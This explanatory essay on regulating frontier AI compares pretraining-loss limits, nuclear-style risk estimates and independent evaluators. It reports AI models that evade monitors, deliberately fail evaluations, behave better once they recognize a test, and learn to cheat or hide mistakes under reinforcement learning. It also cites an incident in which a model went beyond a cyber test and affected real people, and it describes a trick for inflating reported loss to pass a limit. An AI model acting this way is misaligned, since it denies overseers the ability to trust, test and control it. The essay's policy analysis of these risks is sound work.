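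Kaplan still treats loss as informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answered without a long chain of reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. He writes that loss tends to give a "lower bound" on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. This is useful for research because a company can forecast roughly how strong a model will be when pretraining ends. But a regulator who wants to keep models below some level of ability needs an upper bound.

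Pachocki had already conceded most of this. He wrote that reasoning dramatically raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity, that perplexity does not reveal what a model can do, and that different companies' scores are not comparable. He added that nobody knows how low loss can go, because some of any text is unpredictable. The same drop in loss could therefore be a large advance or a modest one. A model whose loss on OpenAI's code falls from 0.76 to 0.68 has removed half of its avoidable error if the lowest possible loss is 0.60, but only 17 percent if it is 0.30.

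Loss is also a weak proxy for danger, even when it tracks ability well. Two models with the same loss and the same benchmark scores could differ in whether they deceive the people supervising them. Pachocki's design handles this better than a fixed limit would, because it moves to the next limit only after monitoring has improved. The quality of that monitoring milestone may matter more than the exact loss.

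### Moving the number

Kaplan also objects that a company could change its loss by adjusting how it sets up training or formats the test. Companies have had little reason to do this so far because they use loss to plan expensive training runs, so a false figure would mostly mislead their own researchers. A limit would reward them for reporting a higher loss than their models really have, an example of Goodhart's law.

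Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, but it has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z because it gives that letter zero probability.

A less extreme trick would also work. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70 and the minimum allowed is 0.75. Its developer makes the model reserve 10 percent of the probability at every step for a symbol that never occurs in real text. Every correct token now gets 90 percent of its former probability, so the loss rises by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, to 0.81, and the model passes the test. When customers use the model, the developer deletes the symbol and recovers the original probabilities, so the model's abilities are unchanged.

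An inspector with access to the probabilities would catch this trick in minutes. It would be harder to prove that a company had deliberately left certain kinds of code out of the training data to make the model do badly on the test. A company could also stop pretraining just above the minimum and feed the model the rest of the text in a later stage, so any rule would need to define where pretraining ends.

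Honestly reported figures can also mislead, because each company uses its own test. Anthropic measures loss on its own code in its own units, so Kaplan warns that only the shape of its curve is comparable with OpenAI's. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale cannot be applied at Anthropic until somebody works out the equivalent.

The way a model divides text into tokens causes a similar problem. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, and the negative logarithms for the whole file add up to 300 for each. A model that splits the file into 300 tokens has a loss of 1.0 per token, while one that splits it into 250 longer tokens has a loss of 1.2. OpenAI changed its tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published curve may not correct for the change. Measuring loss per character avoids the problem.

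A shared test would solve much of this problem. OpenAI could hardly share its codebase, since rivals would learn its secrets and could train on the test. But an independent group could collect text written after the models had finished training, measure loss per character, and use new text for each round of testing. Ivanov did roughly this for models whose parameters anyone can download. Testing unreleased models this way would require access to them inside the companies.

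### The shift to reinforcement learning

Kaplan also thinks a limit on loss could make AI more dangerous. A company that cannot improve its models by pretraining will put more effort into reinforcement learning, and might pair a smaller pretrained model with much heavier training afterward. Reinforcement learning may teach a model to cheat on a task or hide a mistake if doing so earns a reward. Navies similarly shifted to building cruisers when the Washington treaty limited battleships.

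The size of this effect is hard to guess. Companies already have strong commercial reasons to do as much reinforcement learning as is profitable, so a limit would add only the chips and researchers it freed from pretraining. Kaplan describes the evidence as preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage, and says there is no firm science of alignment yet. But pretraining takes a large share of a frontier company's effort, and the company is unlikely to leave that effort unused.

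### How much would a limit slow progress?

Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher working with the group Aether, tried to estimate how fast models improve when their loss stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models, meaning models whose parameters are public. They came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters. He measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model on recent text, corrected for differences in tokens, and fitted the equation:

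ECI score = *a* + *b* × loss + *c* × release date

The coefficient *c*, the yearly improvement that loss does not explain, was estimated at 6.9 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight reasoning models as a whole were improving by 13.3 points a year, so *c* was 52 percent of the total, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

If the result applied to the leading companies, a limit on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Gaining 10 ECI points would then take about 17 months instead of nine, with a range of 12 to 26 months across the interval.

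The equation accounts for 90 percent of the variation in scores. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which partly answers the complaint that OpenAI's curve might only reflect a growing emphasis on code in training. Results for a single company's models differed more but stayed within the margin of error.

Ivanov is not sure that his estimate would hold for closed models, or under a real limit. If pretraining could not improve, companies would work harder on everything else, and models might gain more than 6.9 points a year. His sample also contains only reasoning models, so it misses one-off jumps like the 15.5-point rise from GPT-4o to o1 at the same loss. A new training method that produced a similar jump could make a limit nearly useless for a year.

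The slowdown could also be larger, because developers often distill open-weight models from stronger closed ones. Some of the improvement that Ivanov found at a fixed loss may therefore have come from other companies' pretraining. If a limit held those companies back too, there would be less to copy. These effects push in opposite directions, so the 52 percent is a reasonable starting point but not a forecast.

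### Kaplan's other measures

Mowshowitz complained in November that Anthropic preferred capability tests to perplexity but had not named a concrete measure. In reply, Kaplan named three measures he wants alongside loss, which Faisal describes as a capability score taken after all training, such as the ECI; tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Kaplan also supports sharing loss data between companies and letting outside auditors check the figures.

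A capability score would have ranked o3 above GPT-4.5, but text-prediction loss did not. However, like other capability tests, such a score comes late, and its benchmarks become less useful over time. Tests of evasion best match the purpose of the limits, which is to keep people able to supervise these systems. They are also the easiest tests for a capable model to fail on purpose, so a reassuring result would need careful checking.

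The speed of AI research bears most directly on what Kaplan says he wants to prevent, AI improving itself without human oversight, but it is also the hardest of the three to measure. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had unusually good access to the company, but much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors, so readers could not check METR's conclusions.

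Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already reported how much of the company's AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its compute. If every company published a compute breakdown that separated pretraining from reinforcement learning, outsiders could see whether a limit on loss was causing the shift that Kaplan fears.

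Pachocki lists what perplexity leaves out and asks for other measurements to cover it, so his proposal avoids the McNamara fallacy. Negotiators in a hurry could still settle on the loss limit and put off the rest, because companies already compute loss as a single figure, while nobody has agreed on how to measure evasion or the speed of research. After a few years of seeing only that number, officials might come to think that any company whose loss stayed above the minimum was safe, which is Yankelovich's third step.

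### What a loss limit would still do

A limit on loss would catch efficient training runs that a compute threshold misses, because it applies no matter how little compute a company used to reach that loss. For this reason, one METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity a much better direction than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

A limit on loss would also let a company stop training before it had a model it did not know how to supervise, because the company can track loss throughout pretraining and predict the final figure fairly well from smaller runs. The limit does not require anyone to have thought of the right test. If Pachocki is right that unfamiliar abilities will appear below a loss of 0.70, staying above that figure would delay them even though nobody knows what they are.

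The time gained would be useful only if companies used it to improve monitoring. They could also use it to find better ways to pretrain, a risk that Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, takes from Anthropic's reply. A company would then have improvements ready when the limit moved, and its loss could fall very quickly. If OpenAI's pretraining really did stall for two years, the sharp fall in its loss in 2026 is roughly what the end of a long limit would produce. Moving the limit in small, frequent steps would leave fewer improvements to release at once than moving it in a single large step.

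In late 2026, Anthropic used time instead of loss. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. A waiting period applies however a model was trained, so shifting effort into reinforcement learning would not avoid it. But 14 days is also a fixed number, and the wait ends even if no one has learned to supervise the model, whereas Pachocki's limits would stay in place until someone had.

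## Can AI safety be stated as one number?

Training compute and pretraining loss are proxies for danger. A regulator could instead try to limit the danger itself, by setting the highest probability of catastrophe it will tolerate. Nuclear engineers have worked with such numbers since the 1970s, and people who want them for AI often cite nuclear power as the model.

### The reactor estimates

In October 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, also known as WASH-1400, led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT. Earlier estimates of accident probabilities had varied widely. Before the study, one official asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?", according to a history published by the American Nuclear Society. The study estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

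Large reactors had not run long enough for anyone to count core melts, so the team broke each possible accident into smaller events. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree traces a system's failure back to its pumps, valves and switches.

Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and two emergency pumps each fail once in 100 attempts. If the pumps fail independently, they fail together once in 10,000 attempts, and an accident in which the pipe breaks and both pumps fail happens once in 10 million years. But if a tenth of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as a fire, they fail together about 11 times in 10,000 attempts. The accident is then about 11 times as likely, even though each pump still fails once in 100 attempts.

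A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama had shown the problem that March. A worker using a candle to look for air leaks set fire to some insulation, and the fire disabled many safety systems at once. Operators kept the core cool by improvising with other pumps, and such improvisation is also hard to represent in a fault tree.

The NRC appointed a panel under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The panel could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but it was certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated" (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). It blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of estimating failures with a common cause. It also pointed out that nobody can prove an event tree includes every possible accident.

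The panel still considered the method sound where the data were good enough. Where the data were inadequate, it wanted analysts to state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify (other than bounding) that which is unquantifiable". This would have kept analysts from Yankelovich's second step, giving an arbitrary number to something they could not measure. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience had already established.

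An industry reply, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, argued that the study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high. But it also said the error bars were 13 times too small, so it agreed with the panel's main criticism.

Experience has not settled the matter. American power reactors have had one major core melt since then, at Three Mile Island in 1979, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were one melt per 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one over that period would be 22 percent. If it were one per 2,000, the chance of no more than one would be 29 percent. A tenfold difference in the estimate is therefore hard to detect even after half a century.

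The study was more useful for ranking dangers. It found that small leaks and human errors contributed a lot to the total risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. Six months later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, coolant leaked out, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency cooling.

### What the safety goals did

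An NRC staff paper sets out two numerical goals that the NRC adopted in 1986. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of a quick death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. For the population nearby, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Americans then had about a one in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first goal allowed about one in 2 million. If 10,000 people lived near a plant exactly at the limit, it would kill one of them every 200 years on average. An inspector cannot observe a rate that low, so somebody has to calculate it.

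The goals mainly influenced how the NRC decided whether a safety improvement to an existing plant was worth requiring, and were not themselves a regulation. Another NRC document described risk estimates as "not yet sufficiently precise" to do more than supplement the agency's other methods. The NRC relied on defense in depth, which meant surrounding the fuel with metal cladding, a sealed cooling system and a containment building, so that safety did not depend on any one calculation.

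Even this limited use depended on conditions that AI developers mostly lack. Engineers could test pumps and valves thousands of times and collect their failure rates from many plants. They also knew what had to happen physically before a core could melt, and a plant's design stayed much the same for decades. An AI might also try to defeat its tests, which a pump cannot do. The 1975 study did not estimate the risk of sabotage, the reactor risk most like that of an AI working against its supervisors.

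### Risk thresholds for AI

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers how a regulator might apply these ideas to AI and distinguishes three kinds of threshold. A compute threshold, which Koessler had also helped argue for, is easy to check but is a weak indicator of danger. A capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, is more closely tied to the danger but harder to check. A risk threshold sets how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Risk is what a regulator cares about, but it is the hardest of the three to estimate.

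Other industries already use risk thresholds. Under American aviation rules, failures that would prevent a safe landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of killing a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. They use judgment for the wide range in between.

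Koessler and colleagues thought that a numerical risk limit set in advance would make it harder for a company to decide that whatever risk it had found was tolerable. It could also help companies spend their safety budgets consistently. But they also thought that AI risks were extremely hard to estimate, and that a limit would give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Someone would also have to decide how much danger the benefits of AI could justify, and they thought regulators should do this.

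They recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds and using risk thresholds to help set them. Suppose five groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of success. The yearly risk is then 0.05 percent. If a regulator will accept an increase of 0.05 percentage points, an AI model may at most double each group's chances. But if 50 groups are trying, the same limit allows the model to raise their chances by only a tenth. The capability threshold therefore depends on the number of groups, which is a guess.

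This may be why Koessler and colleagues wanted risk thresholds to inform decisions rather than determine them. Under their proposal, a company would at least have to write down how many attackers it assumes, and others could then dispute the figure.

### Calculating the chance of losing control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and three colleagues wanted to estimate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. They called it the Compton constant, after a story that the physicist Arthur Compton had estimated the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Their paper, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025), begins with games in which a weaker AI model, the Guard, tries to stop a stronger one, the Houdini.

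They rated each model in each role using the Elo system from chess. If *G* and *H* are the ratings of the Guard and the Houdini:

chance that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*) ÷ 400))

A Guard with the same rating as Houdini has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 9 percent chance. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI answers. The table gives their estimates for a Houdini whose general-ability score is 400 points higher than the Guard's.

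| Game | What the Guard has to do | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

The result for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time.

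A company might do better by moving in steps. A trusted model would supervise a slightly stronger one, which would then supervise the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final AI is 800 points stronger than the trusted model, and Guard and Houdini ratings both rise point for point with general ability. Suppose the Guard leads by 400 points when the two models are equally able. Supervising the final AI directly would succeed 9 percent of the time. With four steps of 200 points, the Guard has a 76 percent chance of succeeding at each step and a 33 percent chance of succeeding at all four.

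That 33 percent depends heavily on the Guard's lead, which someone has to estimate from matches:

| Guard's lead at equal ability | Guard's win rate at equal ability | Success over four steps |
|---|---|---|
| 300 points | 85% | 17% |
| 400 points | 91% | 33% |
| 500 points | 95% | 52% |

Engels and colleagues ran 50 wargames for each pair of models. At that sample size, a win rate of 91 percent has a margin of error of about eight points, wide enough to include every row of the table. They narrowed the margin by fitting all the pairs together, but anyone applying the results to superintelligence would have to extend the fitted lines far past the tested models.

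The paper also gives a formula for facing the danger repeatedly. If *p* is the chance of losing control each time and *τ* is the time between occasions:

control half-life = *τ* × ln(½) ÷ ln(1 − *p*)

The half-life is the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50 percent. With one occasion a year, it is 6.6 years if *p* is 10 percent, 69 years if *p* is 1 percent and 693 years if *p* is 0.1 percent. Experts' estimates differ by at least as much as these values of *p*. The paper contrasts Dario Amodei's estimate of 10 to 20 percent with the negligible figure given by Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher.

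Averaging the experts' estimates would not fix this. Suppose an official thinks estimates of 10 percent a year and 0.1 percent a year are equally likely to be right. Their average is about 5 percent, which implies a 35 percent chance of keeping control for 20 years. But taken separately, the two estimates imply chances of 12 and 98 percent, which average 55 percent. The official needs to know the spread of the estimates as well as their average.

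A more basic problem is that the researchers told the Houdinis to win, so the games do not measure the chance that an AI would try to escape without being told to. A probability of catastrophe has to include that chance. Payne made a similar point about deterrence, which depends on what the other side wants. One model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, refused to play the wargame. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that role-playing an escape differs from carrying one out, and they call their work a first step. The games are useful for comparing methods of supervision, but their results are far from a figure that a regulator could put in a rule.

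### A risk that was low for now

AI companies have mostly described the risk in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) calls some dangers "unlikely" or "very unlikely" and some harms "somewhat likely to be mitigated". One section considers whether the company's models might be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend) and cause a catastrophe.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models could not do enough damage and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

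The reason a risk estimate is low matters because it may not hold for the next model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 1 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. Multiplying these gives 0.03 percent. If the next model is more capable, and the chance that it could cause a catastrophe rises to 50 percent, the total rises to 1.5 percent, 50 times as high, even though the company's safety work is as good as before. An official who had seen only the first total would have no reason to expect this increase.

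Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. Examples in that version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outside readers had even less chance of noticing a higher risk.

### When a model recognizes a test

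Estimates based on testing assume that a model behaves the same in use as in the test. But a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it otherwise would. Anthropic listed this among the limitations of its risk report and said that models might recognize tests more often than it believed.

If a model misbehaves in none of *n* independent tests, an evaluator can be about 95 percent confident that its true rate of misbehavior is below 3 ÷ *n*. For a thousand tests, that limit is 0.3 percent. But if the model recognized 950 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only 50 are informative, and the limit rises to 6 percent. The evaluator usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognized, and running another thousand of the same kind would add little information.

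The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem after testing Claude Mythos 5's hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations. The institute had allowed internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested.

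Models could get the same test score whether training had made them safer or they had only recognized the test. If they were safer, the improvement should carry over to ordinary use, but otherwise it might not. Monitoring real use and studying what happens inside the model both help to distinguish these explanations, though neither gives a failure rate as reliable as a pump's.

### Several indicators and a resident inspector

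In September 2026, Anthropic published a set of indicators rather than a single score. These measurements overlap with Kaplan's later list. The company also said that outside evaluators would monitor the figures.

The best-known figure was the share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude leads, which Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. This share doesn't measure how much faster research is going. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast. But METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Both figures can be right because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead and the company may have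 added staff and chips. A limit on one would therefore be a poor substitute for a limit on the other.

Someone also has to check such figures. In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants outsiders to examine it and report their conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, among other things. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what METR publishes, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require some redactions. An inspector inside the company can examine things that no one thought to measure, as the Lewis panel did when it asked what the fault trees had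 left out.

Amodei had compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) rejected the comparison, arguing that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can withdraw its access. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares an office building with some of them. The objection about access is a good one, because a bank cannot remove its supervisor.

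The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic looks weaker because METR's reviewers published criticism of the company's methods in October, when Anthropic still had a veto over their review. Under the newer terms, METR could state its conclusions freely, but because of Anthropic's redactions, readers have to trust METR's judgment much as they would otherwise have had to trust Anthropic's.

### Room for discretion

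People who favor a single binding number can reply that indicators and inspectors leave a company too much room to decide what the evidence means. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research in the same report that applied it. The revision may have been an improvement, but a threshold doesn't constrain a company much if the company can reword it while judging whether it has been crossed.

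Verbal ratings can hide how much a risk has changed. An Anthropic report that METR (2026) reviewed in May rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and by August the rating was "low". Nobody outside the company can tell from the wording whether the risk had doubled or risen a hundredfold. Numerical estimates, even bad ones, would have shown how large Anthropic thought the change was.

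But a binding probability leaves room for discretion too, because someone has to choose the inputs. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the nuclear industry, cites two Tennessee nuclear plants, Sequoyah and Watts Bar, which have the same design and owner. The owner's first calculation made an accident at Watts Bar about 13 times as likely as at Sequoyah. After some recalculation, an accident at Watts Bar was only twice as likely. Some of the changes may have been corrections, but a company facing a limit would have had a strong reason to look only for errors that made its risk estimate too high. A count of training operations is much harder to adjust in this way, but it is also a much less direct measure of danger.

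A regulator can also make several indicators binding by deciding beforehand how to combine them. Suppose a company uses four tests, each of which misses a dangerous model 30 percent of the time, and the misses are independent. If a model has to pass only one of the tests, a dangerous model has a 76 percent chance of being released. If it has to pass all four, the chance falls below 1 percent. This benefit would mostly disappear if the model could detect all four tests, because the misses would no longer be independent.

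The strict rule also stops more safe models. If each test independently fails 10 percent of safe models, requiring a model to pass all four would hold back 34 percent of them. Companies would then press the regulator for exceptions, and whoever granted them would have much of the discretion that the rule was meant to remove.
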